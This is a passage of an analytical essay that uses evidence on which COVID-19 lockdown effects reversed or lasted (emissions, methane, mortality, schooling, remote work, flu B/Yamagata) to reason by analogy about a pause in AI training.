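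Most of the fall in China's emissions of nitrogen oxides, the family of gases that includes nitrogen dioxide, had reversed within two months. *Global tropospheric ozone responses to reduced NOx emissions* compares emissions with a business-as-usual estimate. China's were 18 per cent below the estimate in February 2020 and 6 per cent below it in April, and they stayed 6 or 7 per cent below until at least June. Europe's were 10 per cent below in February, 19 per cent in April and 14 per cent in June.

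### New York, twice

A single fall in pollution that starts in the same week as a lockdown could be a coincidence, but that is much less likely if pollution falls, recovers and falls again in step with the restrictions. New York seems to offer such a case, because the city tightened its rules again in the winter of 2020–21.

Tzortziou and colleagues estimated the city's emissions of nitrogen oxides from satellite images. They rotated each day's image to align the wind direction, averaged the images from May to September, and measured how quickly the plume thinned downwind. The city's emission rate can be calculated from the amount of gas in the plume and the speed at which it disappears. Emissions were 34.5 per cent lower in 2020 than in 2019. They had already been falling by about 4 per cent a year, so roughly 30 per cent is attributable to the pandemic. As a check, the team added up the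 reported declines in traffic, flights, construction and electricity demand, and got 32 per cent.

The evidence for the second fall comes from ground instruments that point at the sun and measure all the nitrogen dioxide in between. Over Manhattan, the gas was 36 per cent below its earlier level in April and May 2020. The gap narrowed to 25 per cent in summer and 22 per cent in autumn, then widened to 32 per cent in winter. By April 2021 the gap was only 11 per cent, and the long-term decline would account for most of that, but in May it widened again to 21 per cent.

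The New York data are good evidence for the first fall in pollution and the recovery, but weak evidence that the second round of restrictions caused another fall. Tzortziou and colleagues found that winter winds helped clear the air over Manhattan, so pollution fell by more than the drop in traffic would explain. The instrument in Queens, about 14 kilometres away, showed almost no second dip, with a gap of 21 per cent in spring 2020 and 4 per cent in winter. In New Haven, Connecticut, the gap shrank from 29 to 8 per cent. New Brunswick, New Jersey, did show a large winter fall, but from only 17 days of readings.

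### Legal orders and voluntary caution

Almost all these estimates combine the effect of legal orders to stay at home with the effect of people staying at home out of fear. Cicala, Holland and colleagues offer one way to separate the two in *Expected Health Effects of Reduced Air Pollution from COVID-19 Social Distancing*. They used daily mobile phone data for every county in the United States and found that vehicle travel had dropped by about 40 per cent by mid-April 2020. States that ordered people to stay at home before 28 March saw only slightly larger drops than the rest.

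If the orders had caused most of the drop in driving, driving should have fallen much more in the states that issued them early. Many of the other states issued orders soon afterwards, which would narrow the gap and make the orders look less effective than they were. But the early states also included some with the worst early outbreaks, where people had more to fear, which would widen the gap. It is still difficult to conclude from a small difference between the two groups that the orders were the main reason Americans drove less.

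Legal orders may have mattered more in Europe. Grange and colleagues used an algorithm to find the date when pollution fell below its forecast. In Spain, that was the day of the national lockdown, but in France it was most often three days earlier. British monitors recorded two drops, one around 16 March, when the government advised people to avoid restaurants and social contact, and another around 23 March, when it ordered them to stay at home.

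The size of the drop also varied with enforcement:

| Country | Rules in spring 2020 | Fall in nitrogen dioxide at roadsides |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Strict and enforced | 57% |
| France | Strict and enforced | 54% |
| Germany | Mostly strong recommendations | 29% |
| Switzerland | Mostly strong recommendations | 17% |
| Sweden | No national lockdown date | 17% |

Sweden's fall gives a very rough idea of how much caution and advice could do without a lockdown. If Spaniards without a lockdown would have been about as cautious as Swedes, caution would account for about 30 per cent of Spain's fall and the orders for the rest. But Spain had a much worse outbreak, so Spaniards would probably have been more cautious. Grange and colleagues note that weather may also explain some of the differences between countries. The American evidence suggests a larger role for fear. Caution and the orders probably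 both mattered, but nobody has a good estimate of how much each contributed.

Europe's pollution fell sharply within days but took months to return. Some governments began lifting restrictions in the second half of April, but by the end of July, only Italy among the six countries studied in detail was back at its forecast level. Slow reopening explains some of this delay, but if fear kept people at home, activity would return as the fear faded, regardless of when governments lifted restrictions.

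How soon an AI company resumed training after a pause would likewise depend on why it stopped. A company that stops because the law requires it will probably start again on the day the law lapses, while one that stops because its own staff have seen something alarming may wait longer, or may restart early if their concern passes.

### Taking the rebound apart

So the lockdowns, or at least the behaviour that came with them, did cause a large fall in pollution. Why did it reverse? Energy researchers often start by splitting emissions into three factors:

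*emissions = activity × energy per unit of activity × carbon per unit of energy*

Each factor has different drivers. Activity depends on what people do and buy. Energy per unit of activity depends on factors such as the efficiency of cars and buildings, and on whether the economy relies more on industries like steel or software. Carbon per unit of energy depends on the mix of coal, oil, gas and other sources. If a lockdown had permanently changed the drivers, one of the last two factors should have stayed below its earlier trend.

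Davis, Liu and colleagues (2022) provide most of the data for a worked example in *Emissions rebound from the COVID-19 pandemic*. They run Carbon Monitor, a project that tracks emissions in near real time, and estimate that the world emitted 35.34 billion tonnes in 2019, 33.32 billion in 2020 and 34.91 billion in 2021. They also cite an estimate that world energy demand fell by 4 per cent in 2020. The example measures activity by world economic output, which shrank by about 3 per cent in 2020 and grew by about 6 per cent in 2021, and assumes that energy demand returned to its 2019 level in 2021.

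| 2019 = 100 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 100 | 94.3 | 98.8 |
| Activity (world output) | 100 | 97.0 | 102.8 |
| Energy per unit of output | 100 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| Carbon per unit of energy | 100 | 98.2 | 98.8 |

Emissions are the product of the three factors in each column. About half of the fall in 2020 came from lower output, a bit under a third from cleaner energy, and the rest from using less energy per unit of output. The 2021 rebound came mainly from growth in output, which alone would have raised emissions by 6 per cent. Lower energy use per unit of output offset 1.7 points of this, and slightly dirtier energy added about 0.6 points.

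The last of these numbers is sensitive to the estimate of energy demand. If demand in 2021 was 1 per cent above its 2019 level instead of equal to it, carbon per unit of energy comes out at 97.8, which means that it kept falling. At this level of detail, the rebound was mostly a return of economic activity, and the figures do not show whether carbon per unit of energy rose again.

The evidence on electricity is clearer. Davis and colleagues did a similar calculation for power stations in China, India, the European Union, the United States, Japan, Brazil and Russia. They found that the largest falls in emissions, in the second quarter of 2020, came mainly from a drop in the carbon intensity of electricity (the carbon dioxide emitted per unit generated). In 2021 carbon intensity rose again, and emissions rose with it. UC Irvine's *Carbon dioxide emissions rebound to nearly pre-pandemic levels*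 reports that emissions were 6.4 per cent higher in the first nine months of 2021 than in the same months of 2020.

Electricity got cleaner during a lockdown because of the order in which power stations run. Wind, solar and nuclear plants cost very little to keep running, so grids normally use what they produce and turn coal and gas plants up or down to meet the rest of the demand. For example, a grid might need 100 units of electricity and get 40 from clean sources and 60 from fossil fuels. If demand drops to 90, the clean sources still supply 40, so fossil plants supply 50. Demand has then fallen by 10 per cent, but emissions have fallen by 17 per cent and carbon intensity by 7 per cent. When demand goes back to 100, fossil plants supply 60 again, and emissions and carbon intensity return to their earlier levels.

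Davis and colleagues interpret the data similarly. Fossil generation fell sharply when demand did and recovered just as quickly. By 2021, emissions from power stations were 1.5 per cent above their 2019 level, although the share of clean electricity had risen slowly throughout and renewables made up 83 per cent of the generating capacity added in 2020.

Idle data centres would be in a similar position during a halt to AI training. Their owners would still have the chips and could switch them back to training as soon as the halt ended.

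### How much of the explanation is causal

The three-factor equation is true by definition, so it cannot identify a cause. In the imaginary grid, it would assign 10 points of the fall to lower demand and the rest to cleaner electricity. But the electricity was cleaner only because demand was lower, so lower demand caused the whole fall. Someone who read the equation as a list of causes might wrongly conclude that the lockdowns had started to decarbonise the grid.

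Fuel prices also affected emissions from the real grids. Natural gas was cheap in 2020 and became expensive in 2021, and Davis and colleagues attribute the sharp rise in carbon intensity in late 2021 to power companies switching from gas to coal. Part of the rebound in electricity emissions therefore had nothing to do with the end of the lockdowns, but nobody has a counterfactual that shows how large that part was.

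Emissions had not returned everywhere by 2021. Flights and road traffic were still below their 2019 levels, which might point to lasting changes in how people travel. But emissions also recovered little in a large group of mostly low-income countries, because their economies were still suffering from the pandemic, not because they had found a cleaner way to live. Davis and colleagues think that world emissions would probably have passed their 2019 level in 2021 without the shortfall in these countries.

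The evidence is strongest that less traffic caused nitrogen dioxide to fall, a finding supported by studies with quite different weaknesses. The timing in Britain and China is also fairly good evidence that pollution came back when people started moving again. The evidence is weakest for carbon dioxide, which has no comparable set of studies, so the argument has to rely on the fact that traffic and power stations produce both gases.

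The claim that activity returned *because* the drivers had not changed rests mainly on accounting and on the common knowledge that cars and power stations last for decades and aren't replaced during a few months at home. A causal test would compare places that changed their drivers during the lockdowns, say by replacing a bus fleet or closing a coal plant, with similar places that did not, and see whether pollution came back by less. None of these studies does that. The claim is probably true for emissions, but the argument about AI depends on it more than on any other step, because the lockdowns would not be comparable to a pause that did change the drivers.

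## What the fall left in the atmosphere

Emissions rose again when traffic and factories resumed, but the rebound did not replace the carbon dioxide that people had avoided emitting in 2020. Unless later emissions make up for it, the air will hold slightly less carbon dioxide for centuries. So the lockdowns had at least one lasting effect, and a short calculation shows how small it is.

### From tonnes to degrees

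Fossil emissions fell by about 1.9 billion tonnes in 2020. Eos' *COVID-19 Shutdowns Saw Human Emissions Slow but Atmospheric Methane Surged* (2026) gives 2.4 billion, which would make each result below about a quarter larger.

1. Oceans, plants and soils absorb more than half of the carbon dioxide that people emit, and over several years about 45 per cent stays in the air. Of the 1.9 billion tonnes, 1.9 × 0.45 = 0.86 billion would have stayed.
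2. Scientists measure the concentration in parts per million (ppm), the number of carbon dioxide molecules in a million molecules of air. In 2024 it rose by 3.73 ppm as the air gained 7.9 billion tonnes of carbon, according to the *Global Carbon Budget 2025*. That makes 2.12 billion tonnes of carbon per ppm, or 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The avoided emissions therefore come to 0.86 ÷ 7.8 = 0.11 ppm.
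3. For an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, the world can emit another 170 billion tonnes, and for 2 °C another 1,055 billion, in Open Climate Data's figures. The extra 885 billion tonnes correspond to half a degree, or 0.56 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. For 1.9 billion tonnes, that is 0.001 °C.

The last step uses all 1.9 billion tonnes because the figure for warming per tonne emitted already accounts for what oceans and plants absorb. That figure also includes some warming from other gases, so it is probably a little high for carbon dioxide alone.

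Human activity is warming the planet by about 0.27 °C a decade, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025*. At that rate, a thousandth of a degree is about two weeks of warming.

The effect is small because the atmosphere already holds so much carbon dioxide. At the 2024 concentration of 422.8 ppm, it holds about 3,300 billion tonnes, and a year of fossil emissions is only about 1 per cent of that. The lockdowns cut one year's emissions by a twentieth. Even a full year without fossil emissions would have avoided only about 0.02 °C of warming.

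This ratio does not apply to AI. Training compute doubles about twice a year, so three-quarters of the running total comes from the latest year. Stopping training for a year would therefore have a much larger lasting effect than the lockdowns did.

### Smaller than the natural variation

The amount of carbon dioxide in the air grew by about 1 ppm more in 2024 than in 2023, although fossil emissions rose by only 1.1 per cent. Most of that extra growth must have come from changes in how much land and oceans absorbed, or from measurement errors. The extra growth was about nine times the 0.11 ppm difference left by the 2020 fall in emissions.

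The lockdowns' effect was somewhat larger in the short run, because oceans and plants take time to respond. More than 90 per cent of a sudden change in emissions shows up in the air within the first year, so carbon dioxide in late 2020 may have been 0.2 ppm lower than it would have been without the lockdowns. That difference is still well within natural variation.

The 2020 fall in emissions is also smaller than the errors in the carbon accounts. For 2024, the rise in atmospheric carbon calculated from estimated emissions and absorption differs from the measured rise by 1.7 billion tonnes of carbon, more than three times the amount the world avoided emitting in 2020. The lockdowns' effect on temperature is also hard to detect. The global average fell from 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels in 2024 to 1.39 °C in 2025 as a warm spell in the Pacific faded, a change about 100 times the lockdown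 effect.

### A two-year shutdown in a climate model

The effect is too small to measure, but researchers can calculate it by running a climate model twice, with and without the fall in emissions. Forster, Forster and colleagues (2020) did this in the first months of the pandemic, in *Current and future global climate impacts resulting from COVID-19*. They chose a severe case. They estimated from mobile phone data that carbon dioxide emissions could have fallen by more than 25 per cent in April 2020. They then assumed that two-thirds of the April cut would last until the end of 2021, and that emissions would return by the end of 2022 to the path implied by countries' existing climate pledges.

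Their simple model, FaIR, approximates the global averages of much larger climate models. It first converts emissions into changes in the balance between the energy that reaches the Earth and the energy that leaves it. It then converts that balance into temperature, treating the planet as a surface layer and a deep ocean. The team ran it 10,000 times with settings drawn from 35 large models, and gave more weight to runs that matched past temperatures.

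In the scenario of a two-year shutdown, the world is 0.01 °C cooler by 2030, give or take 0.005 °C. The arithmetic above gives a similar 0.008 °C, from roughly 14 billion tonnes avoided at 0.56 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. Emissions recovered much sooner than in the scenario, and the shortfall of 4.2 billion tonnes against the earlier growth trend works out at a little over 0.002 °C. The widely quoted hundredth of a degree is therefore several times too high for the lockdowns that took place.

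Forster and colleagues also modelled other recoveries after the same two-year fall. In the strongest green recovery, governments and companies spend an extra 1.2 per cent of world output on clean energy and efficiency, and cut fossil investment. Emissions in 2030 are just over 50 per cent below the baseline, and the world avoids about 0.3 °C of warming by 2050. A more moderate green recovery, with emissions 35 per cent below the baseline in 2030, avoids about 0.2 °C. In a recovery built on fossil fuels, emissions in 2030 are 10 per cent above the baseline.

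The green recovery has about 30 times the effect of the shutdown, and the same investment without a pandemic would have done nearly as much. Forster writes in *Could COVID-19 decide our climate future* that the changes in behaviour "can't be maintained without structural economic change".

But the model cannot show that a shutdown makes such investment more likely. The researchers assumed the 50 per cent cut, and FaIR only calculates its effect on temperature. Fossil emissions reached a record high in 2025, so the world has not followed either green path. The same problem applies to the argument that an AI pause would give time for safety work. A model can estimate the value of that work without showing that a pause would bring it about.

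### Particles and ozone

Power stations and factories also emit sulphur dioxide, which forms tiny particles that reflect sunlight and cool the surface. Forster and colleagues estimate that these emissions fell by about 20 per cent in April 2020. With fewer particles in the air, more sunlight reached the ground, and the surface in their model warmed slightly.

Nitrogen oxides fell by as much as 30 per cent, mainly because of lighter traffic, and this had the opposite effect. It reduced ozone, a greenhouse gas, in the lower atmosphere, which cooled the surface in the model by up to 0.01 °C between 2020 and 2025.

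The two effects nearly cancelled. A small net warming was more likely in the first five years, but the team could not be sure even of the direction of the temperature change before 2025. Particles wash out of the air within days or weeks, so the drop in particles lasted little longer than the fall in pollution. Only the small cooling from lower carbon dioxide emissions remains.

### Why methane rose faster

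The concentration of methane, the second most important greenhouse gas that people emit, surged just as the lockdowns began. It rose by 8.7 parts per billion (ppb) in 2018, 16.2 ppb in 2020 and a record 17.7 ppb in 2021. The annual increase had fallen to 8.6 ppb by 2023, according to Physics Today's *Reduced pandemic emissions contributed to atmospheric methane surge* (2026).

Part of the explanation may be that the lockdowns weakened the process that removes methane. Most methane leaves the air by reacting with hydroxyl, a short-lived molecule made of one oxygen and one hydrogen atom. Hydroxyl forms when sunlight breaks up ozone in moist air. As it reacts with other gases, much of it turns into a related molecule, which nitric oxide from engines and power stations helps turn back into hydroxyl. With less nitric oxide, less hydroxyl re-forms and more methane stays in the air.

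Hydroxyl destroys roughly 500 million tonnes of methane a year, so a drop of only 4 per cent in hydroxyl would leave about 20 million tonnes more methane in the air. At 2.8 million tonnes per ppb, that would add about 7 ppb to the year's methane growth, which is about as much as annual growth increased between 2018 and 2020.

Researchers disagree about how much of the methane surge the fall in hydroxyl explains. *Why methane surged in the atmosphere during the early 2020s* (Ciais, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes 83 per cent of the year-to-year variation in methane growth to the fall and recovery of hydroxyl. The newest of these studies, *Tropospheric Oxidation Chemistry and Methane Growth* (Gaubert, Mirrezaei and colleagues, 2026), puts hydroxyl's share of the 2020–2022 surge at between almost nothing and one-fifth. *Converging evidence for reduced global atmospheric oxidation in 2020*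 (Chen, Zhang and Liang, 2025) and *Atmospheric methane growth rates, 2018-2024, driven mainly by emission changes* (Feng, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) give estimates for 2020 that fall between these two.

| Study | Share from weaker hydroxyl in 2020 | Share over a longer period or in a later year |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 52% (± 19) | – |
| Ciais and colleagues | – | 83% of the year-to-year variation |
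| Feng and colleagues | about 60% | about 20% in 2022 |
| Gaubert and colleagues | 12–31% | 0–20% for 2020–2022 |

Some of the percentages measure different things. Hydroxyl can cause most of the variation in growth from one year to the next even if higher emissions keep growth high throughout. But there is also real disagreement, because researchers can't measure hydroxyl directly across the whole atmosphere and have to infer it from other gases or simulate its chemistry.

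Gaubert and colleagues simulated the chemistry in detail and found that hydroxyl levels resist change, because other reactions replace much of what is lost. They think studies with simpler chemistry exaggerate hydroxyl's role in the methane surge. Their own estimates vary largely because of lightning, which also makes nitrogen oxides. Lightning made up for the missing pollution in simulations using one weather record but not in those using another. Their estimates may be low partly because the methane emissions they used came from an earlier calculation with a fixed assumption about hydroxyl. If that calculation overestimated how much of the surge came from emissions, their estimate of hydroxyl's share would be too small.

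Feng and colleagues' result is uncertain for a different reason, because it depends on whether the satellite readings are corrected for possible bias. With the correction, their estimate of the drop in methane removal in 2020 shrank to about 3 million tonnes, compared with a rise in emissions of 31 million tonnes. They treat the corrected estimate with caution because the correction may remove some of the real change in hydroxyl along with the bias.

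### The case for wetlands

The main competing explanation is wet weather in the tropics. From mid-2020 to mid-2023, the Pacific was in its cool phase, La Niña, which brought heavy rain to parts of Africa and Southeast Asia. Microbes in flooded soil produce methane, so larger wetlands emit more of it.

Carbon isotopes suggest that microbes contributed to the surge in methane. Methane from microbes contains less of the heavier form of carbon than methane from fossil fuels, and between 2020 and 2022 the share of heavier carbon in atmospheric methane fell twice as fast as before. Oh, Bruhwiler and colleagues (2026) used this change in *Isotopic constraints in methane inversions reveal larger trends in wetland emissions* to estimate that microbial emissions were 39 million tonnes a year higher than in 2017–2019, while fossil emissions were 10 million lower. Isotopes alone cannot distinguish wetland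 methane from cattle methane, but much of the increase was in the African and Asian tropics. When the team assumed that hydroxyl had fallen by about 3 per cent, the total rise in emissions needed to explain the surge dropped from 28 to 19 million tonnes. Wetlands and weaker hydroxyl could therefore both have contributed.

The timing suggests that the chemistry mattered most in 2020. Atmospheric methane rose even faster in 2021, when much of the world's traffic had returned, and wetland emissions explain that better than lockdowns do.

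The lockdowns caused only part of the fall in hydroxyl. Huge fires in Australia in early 2020 released carbon monoxide, which uses up hydroxyl. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the fires lowered global hydroxyl by 2 per cent in January and the lockdowns lowered it by 2 per cent in May. Their observations show a larger fall in the southern hemisphere than in the northern, although most of the lockdown cuts in pollution were in the north.

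Still, the effect on methane may have cancelled some of the benefit from carbon dioxide. Estimates of the extra methane left in the air by weaker hydroxyl in 2020 range from about 4 to 18 million tonnes. Over 20 years, methane warms the planet about 80 times as strongly as the same weight of carbon dioxide. If the lockdowns caused half of the extra methane, their share would be equivalent to 0.2 to 0.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or between a tenth and two-fifths of the emissions avoided that year. The extra methane fades over a decade or two, though, while the effect of the avoided carbon dioxide lasts for centuries. An inventory of carbon dioxide would not have included the methane effect, just as a count of halted training runs would not include whatever an AI pause did elsewhere.

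## Which effects of the same lockdowns lasted

Governments closed schools and offices to delay infections, so emissions alone are an odd test of whether the lockdowns had lasting effects. The restrictions also interrupted schooling, sent office workers home and kept other viruses from spreading. Some of these changes reversed within months, as the fall in traffic mostly did, but others have lasted more than six years.

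### Delay with and without a vaccine

In early 2020 there was no vaccine and no proven drug. Countries therefore had to rely on other measures "until pharmaceutical interventions were developed", according to *COVID-19* (2023), a review by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences.

A person who avoids infection in April can still catch the virus in November. Whether the delay saves a life depends largely on the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die, at the time of infection. In an example with invented round numbers, 3 million of a country's 5 million people will eventually catch the virus whatever the government does. The virus kills 1 per cent of those who catch it before vaccination and 0.1 per cent of those who catch it afterwards.

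- Without a lockdown, all 3 million catch the virus before there is a vaccine, and 30,000 die.
- If a lockdown ends too early, the same 3 million catch it some months later, still without a vaccine, and 30,000 die.
- If half the infections come before vaccination and half after, 16,500 die.
- If restrictions hold until everyone has had the vaccine, 3,000 die.

In this example, a delay of any length saves lives only if it moves infections from before vaccination to after it. Every 1,000 infections moved this way means nine fewer deaths, and that reduction is permanent.

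Delaying an infection could help even when it didn't prevent it, because hospitals treat people better when fewer arrive at once, and doctors learned during 2020 which drugs helped. However, Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2024), in *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?*, describe the argument that a strict early lockdown that fails to eliminate the virus may lead to a resurgence, with more deaths than if some people had caught it earlier.

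The earlier example of a pause that halves the danger of the next big AI model works the same way, with safety research in place of the vaccine. Whether safety research can reduce the danger that much is a separate question.

### Places that kept the virus out

According to *Modelling Aotearoa New Zealand's COVID-19 protection framework*, New Zealand aimed to keep transmission to a minimum until most people had been vaccinated. The government closed the border to most travellers and used stay-at-home orders to eliminate three outbreaks between March 2020 and March 2021. By August 2021 the country had confirmed only about 3,000 cases, or 0.06 per cent of the population.

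Even so, it nearly failed. The more contagious Delta variant arrived that month, when only 38 per cent of eligible people had received a first vaccine dose. This time the restrictions failed to eliminate the virus, but they slowed its spread while vaccination continued.

*Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* compares excess mortality, meaning deaths above what earlier years would predict, in 193 countries and territories. Over 2020 and 2021, after adjusting for age, the five with an explicit policy of excluding or eliminating the virus had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected, while the others had 166.5 more. In a country of 5 million, the gap would be about 8,400 deaths.

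Lockdowns can't account for all of that. Five is a small group, and an island's border is easier to close. Islands in general had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000, against 194.3 elsewhere. The five still did much better than the average island. Policy could explain that substantial gap, although they may have had other advantages too.

A count of deaths that stops at the end of 2021 has the same flaw as judging an AI pause before it ends, because some of these places had not yet let the virus in. New Zealand reopened in 2022, after most adults had been vaccinated, and its excess deaths over the whole pandemic stayed far below those of most countries. Hong Kong did much worse. *Comparison of excess deaths and laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 deaths* (Xin, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes how the city kept deaths very low in 2020 and 2021, then had a large Omicron epidemic in 2022. The delay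 had given the city enough time to protect the people most likely to die, but it had not used that time to do so. Vaccines had been available for about a year, and many of the oldest residents had not taken them.

### The argument over spring 2020

Most countries never came close to eliminating the virus, and researchers still disagree about how many lives their lockdowns saved. The Royal Society's summary is titled *Packages of non-pharmaceutical interventions with complementary effects unequivocally reduced COVID-19 infections*, which is also its main finding. According to Scimex's *Combining public health measures kept us safe from COVID-19*, single measures gave only limited protection, but combinations worked. Herby and colleagues, who are economists, conclude that lockdowns in spring 2020 had a "relatively small effect" on COVID-19 deaths.

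These two findings could both be true. The Royal Society looked at infections and at every kind of measure other than drugs and vaccines. Herby and colleagues looked at deaths in Europe and the United States, and only at compulsory measures. They count any policy with at least one compulsory measure as a lockdown, even if that measure is only a mask mandate.

Herby and colleagues also accept only studies that use difference-in-differences, the method behind the comparison of Chinese cities with and without a lockdown. This excludes the Imperial College London forecast that a suppression policy could cut deaths by up to 99 per cent, and a well-known estimate that lockdowns saved three million lives in Europe. They reject the second because it implicitly assumes that people would have taken no precautions on their own. Their objection is fair, because the American phone data showed large falls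 in driving even where orders to stay at home came late.

*Did lockdowns work?*, a book-length version by the same economists, estimates that lockdowns reduced deaths by 10.7 per cent, based on studies of specific measures. That comes to about 23,000 lives saved in Europe and 16,000 in the United States. Studies that use an index of how strict the rules were give a smaller reduction of 3.2 per cent, or 6,000 lives in Europe and 4,000 in the United States. The publisher, a British think tank called the Institute of Economic Affairs, explains that this second figure compares average lockdowns with lighter ones such as Sweden's, not with doing nothing.

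The main technical worry is reverse causality. If governments tighten the rules when deaths are rising, strict rules and high deaths will go together even if the rules work. In comments on the meta-analysis, Chernozhukov, Kasahara and Schrimpf ran a regression much like one in a study it relies on, and found that deaths rose with strictness. Reverse causality is a likelier explanation than lockdowns killing people, and a study with this problem will tend to understate the benefits of lockdowns.

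Herby and colleagues reply that governments mostly copied their neighbours instead of reacting to their own outbreaks. None of 37 European countries had passed one registered death per million on the day its strictness index crossed 60 out of 100. This supports their reply less than it seems to, because deaths come weeks after infection. A government could see an outbreak coming in its case numbers and hospital wards while registered deaths were still few.

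Neither side measured quite what was needed to tell whether the lockdowns prevented deaths or only delayed them. A count of lives saved based on deaths in spring 2020 would include someone who avoided infection in April but died of COVID-19 in January 2021. For someone who avoided infection that spring and had a mild case after vaccination, the count shows at most that they didn't die that April, not that delaying infection until they were vaccinated had a lasting benefit. To measure lasting benefits, researchers would have to follow the same populations until nearly everyone had been exposed to the virus, and estimate how many would have been exposed while unvaccinated if there had been no lockdowns.

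### What children did not learn

The costs of lockdowns could outlast them too. One of the best measurements comes from the Netherlands, where schools closed for about eight weeks in spring 2020. Dutch primary pupils sit national tests twice a year, and that year the tests fell just before and just after the closure, so researchers could compare the pupils' progress with that of earlier years. *The heterogeneity of Covid-19 learning loss across Italian primary and middle schools* gives the result as a loss of about 3 percentile points, or 0.08 standard deviations. That is equivalent to as much as a fifth of a school year, according to *Does COVID-19 persistently affect educational inequality after school reopening?*

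A fifth of a 40-week school year is eight weeks, so on average the children learned almost nothing while the schools were closed. Children from disadvantaged homes lost the most.

The Dutch closure was short, and other countries generally did worse. *The impact of Covid-19 on student achievement* (Di Pietro, 2023) combined studies from many countries and found an average deficit of 0.19 standard deviations, with larger losses in mathematics and science than in other subjects. A deficit of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile. Two other meta-analyses found average deficits of 0.14 and 0.17 standard deviations.

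Learning accumulates, so when schools reopened and lessons resumed at their usual rate, that alone didn't replace what children had missed. To catch up, they had to learn faster than usual for a while, and some did. In rural Tamil Nadu, in southern India, pupils were well behind their 2019 predecessors after 18 months of disruption, but they made up about two-thirds of the gap after schools reopened. The remaining third may persist into adult life. This loss would not have appeared in attendance figures, because the classrooms were full again.

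### Working from home

In the American Time Use Survey of 2019, people did about 7 per cent of their full working days at home. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, who have surveyed American workers every month since May 2020, put the share at about 26 per cent in July 2026 (*SWAA September 2026 Updates*, 2026). They calculate that the pandemic increased working from home by as much as almost 40 years of growth at the earlier rate. Remote work was already spreading, so part of the lasting effect is that the lockdowns brought forward a level it might otherwise have reached around 2060, if at all.

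The share did fall after 2020, most steeply in the first year:

| Full working days done at home, by education | High school or less | 1 to 3 years of college | Four-year degree | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 31.4% | 39.0% | 54.5% | 59.0% |
| 2021 | 23.9% | 30.1% | 40.0% | 43.6% |
| 2022 | 20.3% | 27.6% | 37.2% | 39.5% |
| 2023 | 20.1% | 25.9% | 34.8% | 36.0% |
| 2024 | 20.3% | 25.1% | 33.8% | 36.0% |
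| 2025 | 20.8% | 23.9% | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| 2026 (part of year) | 19.1% | 23.1% | 30.8% | 32.7% |

Barrero and colleagues say these patterns have stabilised since about 2023. That fits the least educated group fairly well, but the figure for people with degrees has kept falling by slightly more than a percentage point a year. The survey also runs online, so it may include too many people who are comfortable with technology, especially among the less educated. Neither the decline nor this possible bias is nearly large enough to cancel out a rise from 7 to 26 per cent.

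The team's 2021 paper, *Why working from home will stick*, written during the pandemic, gave several reasons why not everyone would go back to the office. Working from home had gone better than people expected. Workers and companies had spent money on equipment and time learning to use it. The stigma of working from home as a way to work less had faded. The paper also listed better technology and a lingering fear of crowds.

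Fear of crowds can't explain much of the remote work that remains in 2026. The other reasons are harder to separate, because no experiment has distinguished the effect of learning that remote work was feasible from the effect of buying laptops for it. Still, since mid-2022 the number of days that employers plan to allow at home has closely matched the number that people work there, which is what you would expect if employers had changed their minds. This looks like settled policy rather than a temporary arrangement.

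Some companies tried all this in 2019, but they had to persuade clients to accept video calls while competitors were still visiting in person. The lockdowns made nearly all office employers try it in the same month. This resembles the stag hunt in Carlsmith's account of the AI race. A shared interruption can change what everyone expects of everyone else, and the new expectations can outlast the interruption.

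### A flu lineage that did not come back

Before the pandemic, flu vaccines covered four kinds of virus, two of type A and two of type B. The two type B lineages, B/Victoria and B/Yamagata, had circulated together for decades. Nobody has confirmed a wild B/Yamagata infection anywhere since March 2020.

Measures against COVID-19 also stopped most flu. *Human seasonal influenza under COVID-19* (Dhanasekaran, Sullivan and colleagues, 2022) reports that confirmed cases in the Northern Hemisphere fell from about 50,000 a week in early February 2020 to fewer than 100 a week in May. Flu always declines in spring, but there were still only 200 to 400 cases a week in the first half of 2021, compared with 40,000 to 60,000 at the peak of a normal winter.

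How could a temporary drop finish off one lineage and not the others? Each infected person passes a virus on to some average number of others, the reproduction number. Above 1, infections grow, and below 1 they shrink with each round of transmission:

*infections after n rounds = infections at the start × (reproduction number)<sup>n</sup>*

Suppose B/Yamagata starts with 10,000 infections and a reproduction number of 1.1, and B/Victoria with 150,000 infections and 1.2. Fewer contacts then cut both reproduction numbers by 40 per cent, to 0.66 and 0.72. After 25 rounds of transmission, which for flu take two or three months, about 40 people still have B/Victoria. The expected number with B/Yamagata is 0.3, so most likely nobody has it. When contacts return to normal, B/Victoria spreads again from those 40 people, but B/Yamagata probably doesn't return, even though its reproduction number would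 again be above 1.

The numbers are invented, but B/Yamagata did have both disadvantages. In World Health Organization data, its share of type B cases with a known lineage fell from 89 per cent in 2018 to 7 per cent in 2019 (Paget, Caini and colleagues, 2022, *Has influenza B/Yamagata become extinct*). It also had a lower reproduction number than the other flu viruses and no known animal host (Caini, Meijer and colleagues, 2024, *Probable extinction of influenza B/Yamagata and its public health implications*). The other flu viruses continued to spread in a few regions, B/Victoria in China and the two type A viruses in parts of Asia and West Africa.

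The disappearance is well documented. Laboratories reported scattered cases after March 2020, but most came from live vaccine or data-entry errors, and none of the rest has been confirmed as a wild infection. Caini and colleagues downloaded the World Health Organization's figures three times in eight months, and the count for 2021 fell from 45 to 10 as staff checked the reports. Surveillance is thin in parts of the tropics, so the virus could still be circulating undetected, though this becomes less plausible each year.

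The claim that the lockdowns caused B/Yamagata's disappearance is an inference. In *Molecular Epidemiology and Genetic Diversity of Influenza B Viruses*, Ichikawa, Saito and colleagues (2026) last found B/Yamagata in their samples from Japan in May 2018 and from Myanmar in October 2018, more than a year before the pandemic. They conclude that the pandemic "likely accelerated" an existing decline. The lineage might have died out anyway. But B/Victoria almost vanished in the 1990s, survived in East Asia and spread around the world again in 2001 and 2002, so a rare lineage can recover if it survives somewhere. Most plausibly, B/Yamagata was at a low point and the restrictions kept it from recovering.

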